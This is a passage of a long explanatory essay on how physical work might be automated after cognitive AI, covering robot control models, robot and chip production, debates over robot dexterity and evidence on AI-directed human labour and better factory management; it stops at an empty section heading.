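# Automating physical work after cognitive AI: robots, robot factories and chip fabs

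## Why physical work would be automated after cognitive work

Many researchers who study the economics of advanced AI expect machines to take over cognitive work before physical work, partly because of the skill physical work requires but mostly because robots have to be manufactured. A company can copy a trained AI model at once onto every suitable computer it has. Robots, and the chips that the copies run on, have to be made in factories, which take money and often years to build. If the forecast is right, there will be a period in which AI systems do most of the world's planning, coding and research while people still do most of the lifting, wiring and welding. How long that period lasts depends on how much robots, robot factories and chip plants cost, and on how fast people and machines can build them.

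### Some definitions

Cognitive work is work that a person could do remotely through a computer, such as programming, accounting or engineering design. Physical work is moving, shaping and joining things. Most jobs involve both. Carl Shulman, a researcher who set out an early version of the forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, noted that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things or deciding what to change, and only a limited part of it moving their hands.

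The capital stock is the value of the buildings, machines and infrastructure in use at a given time. If it grows continuously at a rate g per year, then after t years it is e^(gt) times as large as at the start. It has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, which happens at t = ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69 / g. That is its doubling time. A growth rate of 0.59 a year, for instance, gives a doubling time of 0.69 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years. (Over twelve months such a stock grows by about 80%, more than the 59% one might expect, because machines that arrive in January are already helping to make others by June.)

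A shortage of people limits this kind of growth today. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that machines have so far always needed human labour, so anyone who keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to work them. Robots that could do this work would remove that limit. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, is named for the accelerating physical growth that might follow once machines can build more machines without human labour. An industrial explosion requires fully automated industry, in which AI systems and machines run the mines, power plants, factories and building sites, and can together make all the machines they use.

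All of this assumes AI that can do cognitive work, and automating that work is well under way but unfinished. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that by August 2026 AI systems had begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But he also found AI agents clumsy at running something like a small shop, and he had failed to automate his own job.

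### Why cognitive work would come first

The forecast that physical work would be automated after cognitive work rests on an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people struggle to do in their heads but computers could do in the 1950s. His other example is drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which people find easy but computers did not match them at until the 2010s.

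Forethought gives three reasons to expect cognitive work to be automated first. It argues that cognitive tasks cover a narrower range than physical ones, especially in fields such as AI research. They also produce far more data. Office workers write documents and meeting notes all day, and a company could record their screens, whereas somebody has to pay to collect data on how a plumber holds a wrench. Purely virtual tasks also avoid the frictions of the real world.

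The point about range holds for AI research, but not obviously for much else. Cognitive work as a whole includes contract law, film animation and bridge design, which doesn't seem a narrower range than the work on a building site. The point does support the idea that AI companies might automate their own research early and then have a great deal of AI labour to apply to other problems, including robotics. The point about data is stronger, and it fits with Moravec's paradox. People grip and balance without thinking, so almost nobody has written down how they do it.

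Binder thinks AI would have the skill for physical work soon after it has the skill for cognitive work. He argues that an AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects will behave. He thinks robots have lacked a competent controller that was cheaper than a person, rather than a capable body. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

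That argument depends heavily on the word "every". An AI system might do nine remote jobs in ten, including all of AI research, and still be poor at the tenth because it requires something like motor control. In that case, Moravec's ordering would mean a noticeable delay between the automation of most office work and the arrival of a capable robot. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who in 2025 compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, offer a reason to think the delay would still be modest. They name two barriers to useful robots, control and cost. Improving control takes better algorithms and larger AI models, which automated AI research would be producing, but lowering the cost requires companies to build robots in large numbers.

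### Why the physical side would move more slowly

Forethought expects physical automation to start later than cognitive automation and to progress more slowly. It estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Together, these trends make a given amount of AI thinking nearly three times cheaper each year. For robot technology, Forethought suggests that efficiency doubles every one to four years, which is a yearly improvement of 1.2 to 2 times. This range is a guess from a note that Forethought labels as rough. The fast end of the range exceeds the rate of improvement in chips, so the comparison depends mostly on how quickly algorithms improve.

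The delay in copying robots is a better argument because it doesn't depend on a trend. Once a company has trained a powerful AI model, it can run millions of copies in parallel. Forethought expects that even if an engineer perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, industry would still need years to make millions of them, and that a complex factory takes longer to build from scratch than an AI model takes to train. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, also starts from the premise that production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities jumped overnight.

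Shulman argued more generally that AI labour goes first to wherever the returns are highest and the results depend least on equipment that has yet to be built. Better software is the extreme case, since a company can install it on every chip it already has and make them all more useful that day. A better chip design takes months to turn into the first working chips and does nothing for the old ones. On this reasoning, AI systems would next take control of equipment that can already accept their commands, such as cars and existing industrial robots. There are not many such robots, though; Shulman put production at hundreds of thousands a year.

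Cognitive automation faces a similar limit. Running more copies of an AI model eventually requires more chips, which are made on silicon wafers in factories called fabs. Cognitive automation can therefore expand quickly only until all the existing chips are in use. After that, its growth also depends on how quickly fabs and chips can be built.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a research survey by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, also gives an economic reason why attention would eventually turn to robots. It argues that extra cognitive work eventually loses its value without the physical labor to make use of it. Suppose everyone already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision. One more AI chip would then earn less than it cost to make, and AI scientists would be waiting for experiments that nobody was available to run. Robotics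 would then become the most profitable investment. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish how soon thinking would become that cheap, and a company that saw this coming would start building robots well before it happened.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought divides the physical side of the process into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work while AI systems plan, monitor and correct it. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone and get advice in real time, and an AI system that followed a whole site this way could rearrange the work as it progressed. This stage comes first because it needs only cognitive advances. The human workers already exist, like the old chips in Shulman's point about software. He called people a "legacy population" with an enormous number of underused hands and feet.

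The gains would run out, because a person can only work so efficiently. Further demand for labour would then fund the second stage, autonomous robot factories, where robots directed by AI replace human workers. Forethought pictures an array of actuators (devices that turn energy into controlled movement, such as the motor in a robot's joint) spread over many factories, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that the array as a whole can reproduce. A single robot that builds a copy of itself is unlikely. Many of the first robots may be humanoid, because most equipment is designed for people, but later designs could drop the human shape. The early robots might well specialise in making more robots, since that would be the most valuable work.

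The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that could build things faster than large ones can. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast summary, calls it atomically precise manufacturing. It is by far the most speculative of the three stages. Denain and Rivière don't rely on it, and neither do Binder's calculations.

These stages can overlap, and partly do already. Companies run specialised robots alongside human workers, with people in charge of the whole process. Forethought expects AI systems to take over directing the work first, and the human share of physical labour then to fall gradually, until people do only the tasks where they keep a strong comparative advantage. Each stage is defined by who does most of the work, and no particular date separates it from the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect a fairly gradual start,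 because human workers would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, while AI systems designed the robots and managed the workers.

Companies can start building the factories before the AI is ready, and whatever they build now shortens the wait later. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and 80,000 Hours reports that the output of AI chips has been doubling roughly every year. The humanoid figure deserves some caution, because most buyers so far have wanted the robots for research or marketing, and few of the robots do much useful work.

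Forecasters disagree about how much the automation of cognitive and physical work will overlap. 80,000 Hours describes two camps, and it is mainly the faster one that expects a clear sequence, with cognitive work automated first. In that camp's forecast, AI research automates itself over three to twelve months while the rest of the world changes little, and the industrial explosion follows. People in the slower camp, many of them economists, put more weight on chips and robots and less on algorithms. They expect cognitive, technological and industrial change to speed up together over five to twenty years.

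### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines could multiply by building one another is older than modern AI. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-reproducing machines. He also worked out how to compute the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output, now called the von Neumann growth rate. This rate becomes relevant to AI once an economy can produce robots, because its workforce is then no longer fixed.

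Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, added machine workers to a standard model of economic growth. In his model, computers first take the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, which makes human labour in the remaining jobs more valuable. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs and can eventually replace people in most of them. Hanson assumed that producers can make any form of capital, including machine intelligences, and put it to work without delay, so his model has no separate stage for automating physical work.

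Shulman's 2023 interview reintroduced a delay between the automation of cognitive work and that of physical work. His sequence begins with software, followed by people doing physical work under AI direction. Car plants are then converted to make robots, an idea he based on the conversion of American industry in the Second World War. Finally, robots build more robots and more factories. Forethought's 2025 note follows much the same order and names the stages.

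In 2026 researchers made more detailed estimates, starting from opposite assumptions about automation. Denain and Rivière ask how many robots industry could make if demand suddenly soared while human engineers, managers and factory workers still ran everything. They mostly leave out robots that help build robots, because they expect these to matter only once many capable robots are already at work. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder assumes full automation but otherwise keeps technology at its present level. He calculates how fast the whole stock of machinery could reproduce itself, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. His result applies to an economy already reorganized for growth, with a larger share of mining and heavy manufacturing and a smaller share of services and consumer goods than the present American economy.

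## How AI systems control robots, and what robots can do now

Binder's calculation assumes that machines can do all the physical work that industry needs. Factories have used robot arms since 1961, when the first one started work in a General Motors plant in New Jersey, but mostly for movements that an engineer worked out in advance. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the first arm had no computer and moved through a recorded list of positions. Fixed movements work only if every part arrives in the same place. To pick loose parts from a bin, a robot has to look at the heap, choose a part and find a way to grip it, because no two heaps are alike. Fully automated industry would need that kind of control for a very wide range of tasks.

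### From camera image to movement

Suppose a robot has to empty a bin of mixed washers, brackets and hoses into sorted trays. The models of Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose control software for robots, show how a current system might do it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper that has two parallel fingers. One camera sits between the arms and another on each wrist. The robot also measures the angles of its joints and how far its grippers are open, but it has no touch sensors. It could see a washer between its fingers but couldn't feel the washer slip. (Some research robots do have touch sensors in their fingers, and a control system can take the readings as one more input alongside the images.)

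Planning comes next. A model looks at the images and the overall instruction and writes out a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the rubber washer". It does this only occasionally, since a robot doesn't need a new plan many times a second. But words leave out a lot of detail, such as how to grip the handle when opening a fridge door. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an image generator that draws what the cameras should see when the step is nearly done. For the washer, it would draw the gripper closed around it.

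All this then goes to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In both Physical Intelligence models, most of the network is a vision-language model with about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which learned about objects and language before any training on robots. A smaller part, the "action expert", has 860 million parameters and only produces movements, as a short sequence of future joint positions spaced a fiftieth of a second apart. The robot often carries out just the first part of the sequence before the model predicts a new one from new camera images, so if the washer rolls away, the arm can follow it.

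The action expert starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a plausible movement, a technique called flow matching. This avoids averaging different ways of doing the same task. If half the training examples showed people picking up a bracket from the left and half from the right, a network that learned the average movement would drive the gripper straight into the bracket.

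Finally, a motor controller moves each joint towards its target. Ai and colleagues used a simple and very common kind, which sets the turning force by a rule like this:

force = a × (target angle − actual angle) − b × (speed of the joint)

The first term pulls the joint towards the target, and pulls harder when the joint is further away. The second acts as a brake, so the arm doesn't overshoot. The constants a and b depend on the robot.

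Computing speed seriously limits how networks can control robots. If a network takes a tenth of a second to compute its answer, a robot that follows 50 commands a second will have carried out five more before the answer arrives. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence announced a method for keeping large models fast and precise despite such delays. Even so, the models that guide the fingers are tiny compared with the leading language models. A large, slow model could still choose which part to pick up next.

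### How the models learn

Robots learn most of their skill from recordings of people steering them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method. An operator moves one copy of the robot by hand while a second copy matches it, or wears a headset and steers the robot with hand controllers. The operator repeats a ten-to-thirty-second activity hundreds of times, and the developers train a network to imitate the recordings. For their 2025 model, Amin and colleagues started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many different robots.

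Imitation has two weaknesses. A small mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a bigger one. And a robot that only imitates can't do better than its operators, who are often slow because they are working through a machine.

Video of people working with their own hands is much cheaper to collect. Brooks cites a press report that Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up, and he notes that Figure, another humanoid maker, also plans to train its robots on first-person video. Ai and colleagues also used such video, along with failed attempts by earlier robots. Failures would normally teach bad habits, so they labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt asks for a fast, high-quality attempt. Without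 the labels, the model did worse on all of the laundry, coffee and box tasks in the comparison.

Developers can also let virtual robots practise in a simulator, where thousands can run at once and nothing breaks. But simulated friction, cloth and cable don't behave quite like the real things, so a skill that depends on them may fail on a real robot.

The last method is reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and learns from the results. Amin and colleagues have a person mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Each time step costs the robot one point, and a failure costs it a large number of points at the end, so a good attempt is one that succeeds quickly. A second network, called the value function, learns to look at the camera images and estimate the score still to come. A value V of −1,000 means that the robot probably has about 1,000 steps left. The "advantage" of a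 stretch of movement is then:

advantage = points during the stretch + V at its end − V at its start

If V goes from −1,000 to −900 over 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000, or 50. The robot is 50 steps further ahead than expected, or one second further ahead at 50 commands a second. The developers label movements that score above a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The model trains on both kinds, but the developers always give it the positive label when the robot is working. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong, and these corrections automatically get the positive label.

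This practice can take little robot time. To improve T-shirt folding, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds. Since a successful attempt had to finish within 200 seconds, a round would take roughly 17 robot-hours, or an afternoon for four robots, not counting the time people spent resetting the scene. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with expert corrections. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. People still had to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene, so the robots weren't learning on their own.

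### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

Amin and colleagues trained a separate version of their model for each kind of task. The table gives the results after practice, and the last column compares them with the same robots' results after imitation alone.

| Task | Time limit | Success rate | Gain from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | over 90% | 50% more successes per hour |
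| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | below 90% | successes per hour more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | over 90% | successes per hour more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | about 90% for folding and for labelling | successes per hour doubled |

The time limits are generous, since most people could fold a T-shirt in well under 200 seconds and ten minutes is a long time for a cardboard box. Even so, most of the failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time. The comparisons are only with other versions of the model and other ways of training it, so they don't show how the robots would compare with a human barista or packer.

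The same robots also ran for long stretches. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. A long run can still include many failures. If the coffee robot took the full 200 seconds for each drink and succeeded 90% of the time, it would have failed on about 23 of 234 attempts, or roughly once every half hour.

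Practice can also remove a particular fault, which may matter more to a factory than better average performance. In one experiment, a robot folding T-shirts often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

The 2026 model is more general. Ai and colleagues found that it roughly matched the specialists at laundry, espresso and boxes without extra training for each task, and got through more boxes and more of the difficult laundry per hour. Its training data included recordings of earlier models, including specialists, doing tasks, and performance fell when the developers left those recordings out. They also found that, in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, the model followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than the two previous models did.

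In their most interesting experiment, Ai and colleagues had the model fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which nobody had collected any laundry data. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, although the operators of the smaller robots had usually approached it at an angle. It did about as well as ten experienced operators, who had steered robots for an average of 375 hours but had never tried this task on these arms. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model succeeded 80% of the time. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison between AI and people, since both controlled the same unfamiliar arms, but it shows little about how either compares with a person folding a shirt by hand.

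Physical Intelligence claims only "initial signs" of general ability. The highest success rates come from Generalist AI's announcement of *GEN-1*, a rival model released in 2026. The company reports success rates above 99% on several simple tasks, at up to about three times the speed of earlier models, after only about an hour of training on robot data, though the model had already trained on a very large collection of other data. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the company's average success rates were 19% for models that learned each task from scratch, 64% for its previous model and 99% for GEN-1.

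One of the company's examples resembles the bin of parts. When somebody knocked a washer out of position, the robot could put it down and grip it again, push it partly into its slot to turn it, or use its other hand. A robot that can recover like this doesn't need to get every grip right the first time.

For many industrial jobs, though, a 99% success rate is still low. Digital Today, a news site, reports that GEN-1 assembles a box in about 12.1 seconds. At that speed, a robot that got one box in a hundred wrong would fail about every 20 minutes. That might be tolerable in packing, where someone can throw the box away, but it could be expensive on an assembly line where one bad part stops the next ten machines.

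### Robots in warehouses and laundromats

Some of these models already do paid work. Ultra, a partner of Physical Intelligence, uses a fleet of robots to pack online orders in warehouses across the United States, and says it is growing towards hundreds of deployments (Physical Intelligence, 2026). It reports a full shift of packing at 96.4% autonomy. Remote workers step in when a robot gets stuck, and their corrections become training data for the next model.

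The other partner, Weave, folds customers' clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, also with remote specialists who can take over. When the developers included Weave's own recordings in the model's early training, repeated failed grasps per load of laundry fell by 42% and human interventions fell by 50%.

Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, people controlled its robot for 3.6% of the shift, or about 17 minutes in eight hours. At that rate, one remote worker could in theory look after more than 25 robots. The real number would be lower, because two robots might get stuck at once and the worker would need a moment to work out what had gone wrong, but the robot still saves a lot of labour at that packing station.

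All of the success rates, speeds and autonomy figures above come from the companies that make or use the models, including the figures reported by news sites. The companies chose the tasks, and they are more likely to publish results from their best shifts than from their worst. Each deployed robot also does a single job at a fixed place, with a person on call, which is much less demanding than repairing a pump or wiring a new factory.

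### Would AI that can do every remote job also be able to run robots?

Binder thinks it would, because the nuclear industry's remote manipulators did skilled work when people controlled them. He adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. He also expects automated industry to need less dexterity than industry does now, because engineers designed today's processes around workers with hands, whereas a robot can have a screwdriver built into its arm and not need to hold one.

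The manipulators are weaker evidence than they first appear, because their operators had some feeling for what the machine was touching as well as human intelligence. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, developed such machines for nuclear work, and Gizmodo reports that they returned "force feedback" to the operator. The robots that fold laundry today have much less of this feedback. The split hook is a better comparison, although its cable also passes some of the load back to the wearer's shoulder.

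Brooks thinks this missing sense of touch is the main problem. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She takes seven seconds in the first video. Before the second, the researchers anaesthetise her fingertips, and she fumbles with the matches and takes four times as long.

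Brooks also disputes the common argument that robots will learn dexterity from huge quantities of examples, as computers learned speech, images and language. In those fields, he says, engineers first turned the raw signal into a form that a network could learn from. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone industry, where engineers had spent decades learning how to record and send speech intelligibly. Nobody has done the same for touch. Even a million hours of video of people fitting connectors would not record how hard they pressed.

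He also doubts that developers are training robots to learn the right thing. A standard robot model maps what the sensors report at this moment to a movement. Brooks suspects that people follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. The idea that humanoids will do people's manual jobs just as well and more cheaply at any time within decades is, to him, "pure fantasy thinking", a phrase that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated in *Fortune* while investors were putting billions of dollars into such robots. (Brooks has a commercial interest too: his company makes warehouse robots on wheels, and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids.)

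Brooks and Binder are to some extent arguing about different machines. Brooks disputes the claim that a humanoid can do any human job without changes to the job. Binder's argument requires only that some collection of machines can do industrial work, and it allows the work to be changed to suit them. Brooks could be right about humanoids in people's homes even if a factory with specialised arms and redesigned parts ran without people.

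The match experiment also supports Binder more than Brooks seems to allow, because the woman did light the match, though it took her four times as long. A person that slow would struggle to keep a job, but a robot can also work at night. If it ran for all 168 hours of the week at a quarter of a person's speed, it would do slightly more than a person does in 40 hours, though it would need some of that time for repairs. The comparison is also too favorable to the robot because only the woman's fingertips were numb, and she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

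Later results have somewhat weakened Brooks's case. To show how far robots had to go, he cited fifteen tasks that Holson had proposed as a robot Olympics, all easy for an eight-year-old. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult tasks in its own "Robot Olympics" experiments by giving its latest model extra training. Ai and colleagues' later model could make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out without that extra training.

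But Holson's own explanation for the success with laundry supports Brooks. The operator and the robot can see whether they have hold of a towel, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter much. Making espresso lies somewhere between handling laundry and fitting a connector into a socket, because the robot has to press down the ground coffee and lock the metal filter holder into the machine. Amin and colleagues' robot did both without touch sensors. It may have sensed force indirectly, because when something resists an arm, the arm's joints stop short of their target angles, and the robot measures those angles.

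The shortage of physical data is probably less severe for any one task than for robots in general. A few hundred attempts considerably improved T-shirt folding, but they followed tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* likewise reports that more data in early training raised success on later tasks that had only 5.6 hours of data of their own. Neither result settles whether more data of the same kind would teach a robot to work by feel. Some researchers are trying to collect better data. In Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The hand's touch sensors record each contact while the person feels some of the force in the robot hand's joints.

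None of this directly tests whether a much more intelligent AI would need less physical data. The best hint is an early experiment with the 2026 Physical Intelligence model and an air fryer. BusinessGhana reports that the model succeeded only 5% of the time at first, and 95% of the time after a researcher spent about half an hour improving the explanation of the task. The robot evidently could already make the necessary movements but lacked good instructions, which an AI capable of all remote work should be able to write. But better instructions can't help much when the robot can't make the movement. Generalist AI describes that missing ability as "an intuition of physics, compiled into reflex and muscle memory", which seems different from the skills used in office work.

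An experiment could test which view is right. Skilled human operators would control a robot that has cameras but no touch feedback, and try a task that people do largely by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel. If they learned to do it at a useful speed, the hardware would be good enough and control would be the missing part, as Binder believes. If they succeeded only after researchers added touch feedback, Brooks would be right about that task, and a more capable AI would struggle too without better sensors.

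Finding out whether general intelligence is enough to control robots would require a second comparison, in which researchers keep the robot and its training data the same but swap in successive AI models that are better at remote work. If Binder is right, each new model would need less practice to learn unfamiliar physical tasks. If scores on tasks done by feel instead stayed flat until the robots had collected many more hours of contact data, automating office work would not be enough to produce dexterous robots, and somebody would first have to pay to collect that data.

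## People working under AI direction

People already have the sense of touch that robots lack. An AI system that could plan a building but had no robot able to join two pipes behind a wall could tell a plumber how to join them. Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. That would greatly speed up the arrival of robots, since people would have to build most of the first robot factories. The evidence on workers, firms and machines points to a smaller increase, perhaps two- to fivefold.

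### One building site

Suppose a contractor has 200 workers building a factory, and their phones send video to an AI system that also has the drawings and the delivery schedule. A plumber is about to hang a pipe where the drawings show it. But the video shows that an earlier crew installed a beam eight centimetres out of place, so the pipe would now block a cable tray that electricians are due to fit on Thursday. The system works out a new route, tells the plumber through an earpiece where to drill instead, and corrects the electricians' drawing. Without the system, the electricians would probably have found the problem on Thursday, and the plumber would have had to take the pipe down.

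After analysing a few weeks of video, the system could also change how the site works. If plumbers spent an hour a day fetching fittings, it could ask the supplier to pack the fittings for each room in a separate box. It could also coordinate crews that never meet. If rain delayed the roof, it could find other work for the forty people due to start underneath, rebook the crane and postpone a delivery of plasterboard, all within a minute. A good site manager does these things too, but can't watch 200 people at once.

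The possible gain depends on how much time people lose now. Say a plumber spends four hours of an eight-hour day fitting pipe and four waiting, fetching things and redoing work. If AI direction removed half the lost time, he would fit pipe for six hours, or 50% longer. If it removed all the lost time, his output would double, and he would have to work faster to produce any more. Some waiting would remain however good the planning was, because concrete takes time to harden.

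Workers might dislike working this way, because a camera would follow them all day and a voice would correct them. Forethought concedes that the extra productivity might come with less freedom, and it expects the speed of adoption to depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

### Could advice make an average worker one of the best?

Forethought gets its tenfold figure by multiplying three gains. It expects individual workers to become about twice as productive and better-run organisations to triple output. It also expects the number of manual workers to double, as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

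Forethought's factor of two for better workers is based on studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation was 20% of average output. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study gives 1.9 times. About one worker in 740 is that far above average, so doubling output requires AI to make the average worker slightly more productive than the best of 740. Raising everyone by one standard deviation, roughly to the level of the best worker in six, would increase output by only 20%.

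Forethought rounds up because AI might find methods that no worker uses today. That seems reasonable for the parts of a job that depend on knowledge, such as choosing the order of steps or noticing a fault early. Advice helps much less with strength, stamina or a steady hand, which workers have to build up through practice, if they can build them up at all.

A comment on Forethought's note passes on the opposite objection, from David Manheim, that the estimate may be too low. He argues that worker quality isn't normally distributed and that the best workers may be many times better than the average. Forethought cites a study in which the monetary value of workers one, two and three standard deviations above average was 2, 7 and 25 times the median. This seems unlikely to apply to bricklaying, since nobody lays 25 times as many bricks as a colleague. It could apply to repairs, where one mechanic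 might spot in ten minutes a fault that would otherwise stop a machine for a day. AI direction would probably help most with jobs of that kind.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice affected hands-on work by 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, which is not a significant difference. The researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have moderately reduced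 the chance of success or greatly increased it.

This was a weaker kind of help than Forethought has in mind. The models didn't watch the participants work, so novices had to notice their own mistakes before they could ask about them. The models are also more than a year old. But the participants resemble the office workers who would be new to manual jobs, and for them a knowledgeable assistant was not enough to replace training.

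### How much better could firms be run?

Forethought's largest factor is a threefold gain from better organisation. Forethought takes the spread of productivity between firms from three papers and calculates that a firm two standard deviations above average, roughly the best of 44 firms, is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. It uses two standard deviations here rather than three because AI direction would do little to improve a firm's equipment quickly.

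In a typical American manufacturing industry in 2015, a plant at the 75th percentile made about 150% more revenue per hour of work than a plant at the 25th, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Product Helps Us Understand Economic Performance By Industry* (2019). But revenue per hour is a poor guide to how well a plant is run, because it also depends on equipment. Ten people with new automatic presses will produce more per hour than ten people with old manual ones, and advice can't replace the old presses.

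The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces these statistics jointly with the Census Bureau, also publishes total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of all inputs combined. Binder uses this measure in a later part of his series. He finds that a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He treats only about a third of the measured spread as something AI could close, the part that correlates with differences in management, research, information technology and workers' education. He attributes the rest to factors such as location, pricing and data errors. This implies a gain of about 12 to 15% for a typical manufacturing industry, compared with 200% for Forethought's factor of three.

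The two estimates answer somewhat different questions. Binder is estimating how fast a fully automated economy could grow, so he considers how much plants could save on machines and materials as well as on labour. Forethought considers a period when human physical labour is still scarce, so a plant that needs less of it would be much more valuable. Binder's estimate of a third may also be too low, because rough measures of management will miss some of what good managers do. Even so, closing the whole gap to the 90th percentile would raise output by only 50%, well short of threefold.

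### What happened when Indian factories got better management

A randomized trial in India shows what better management can do with the same workers and machines. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which covered 28 plants belonging to 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai that had about 270 employees each on average. Consultants spent a month studying each plant in the experiment and recommending changes, then stayed four more months in the treatment plants to help carry them out.

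They recommended 38 practices, all standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as keeping the floor tidy and reviewing defects every day. The plants already had much of the information they needed. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them. An AI system would be very good at this kind of monitoring and analysis.

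Output rose by 9.4% relative to the control plants, and total factor productivity by 16.6%. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, reports that defects fell by about half. The Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the same trial puts the fall at about a third. According to J-PAL, checking and mending cloth took up 19% of the plants' workforce, so even perfect quality control could have freed only about a fifth of the workers for other work.

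Advice alone achieved much less than advice with support. The control plants, which got only the month of study and the recommendations, adopted an extra 12% of the 38 practices, while the treatment plants adopted an extra 38%. Many directors doubted at first that the changes would work, so the consultants had to persuade them by trying the easiest ones in one part of the factory. The trial had at most six full-time consultants, whereas an AI system could support every plant in a country at once in this way. It would still have to persuade the directors, unless they had already handed over control.

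When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants in the treatment group had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Plants were more likely to drop a practice if the manager had changed or the directors were busy. Worker productivity was still 35% higher than in the control group, although the researchers estimated it indirectly because they couldn't afford to collect detailed output records. AI managers wouldn't leave or run out of time, so their improvements might last longer.

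The firms in the trial were not typical of factories everywhere. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010), an early draft on the same trial, reports that the consultants offered free help to 66 firms and only 17 agreed to commit the necessary management time. Most of the 17 lacked basic procedures that comparable firms in richer countries had used for decades, so they probably had more room to improve than a well-run German or Japanese plant. The draft also argues that the long-run gains should be much larger, because the firms had not yet changed their staffing, investment or products. But the 35% gain found in 2017 is still far less than a tripling.

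### Do the gains overlap?

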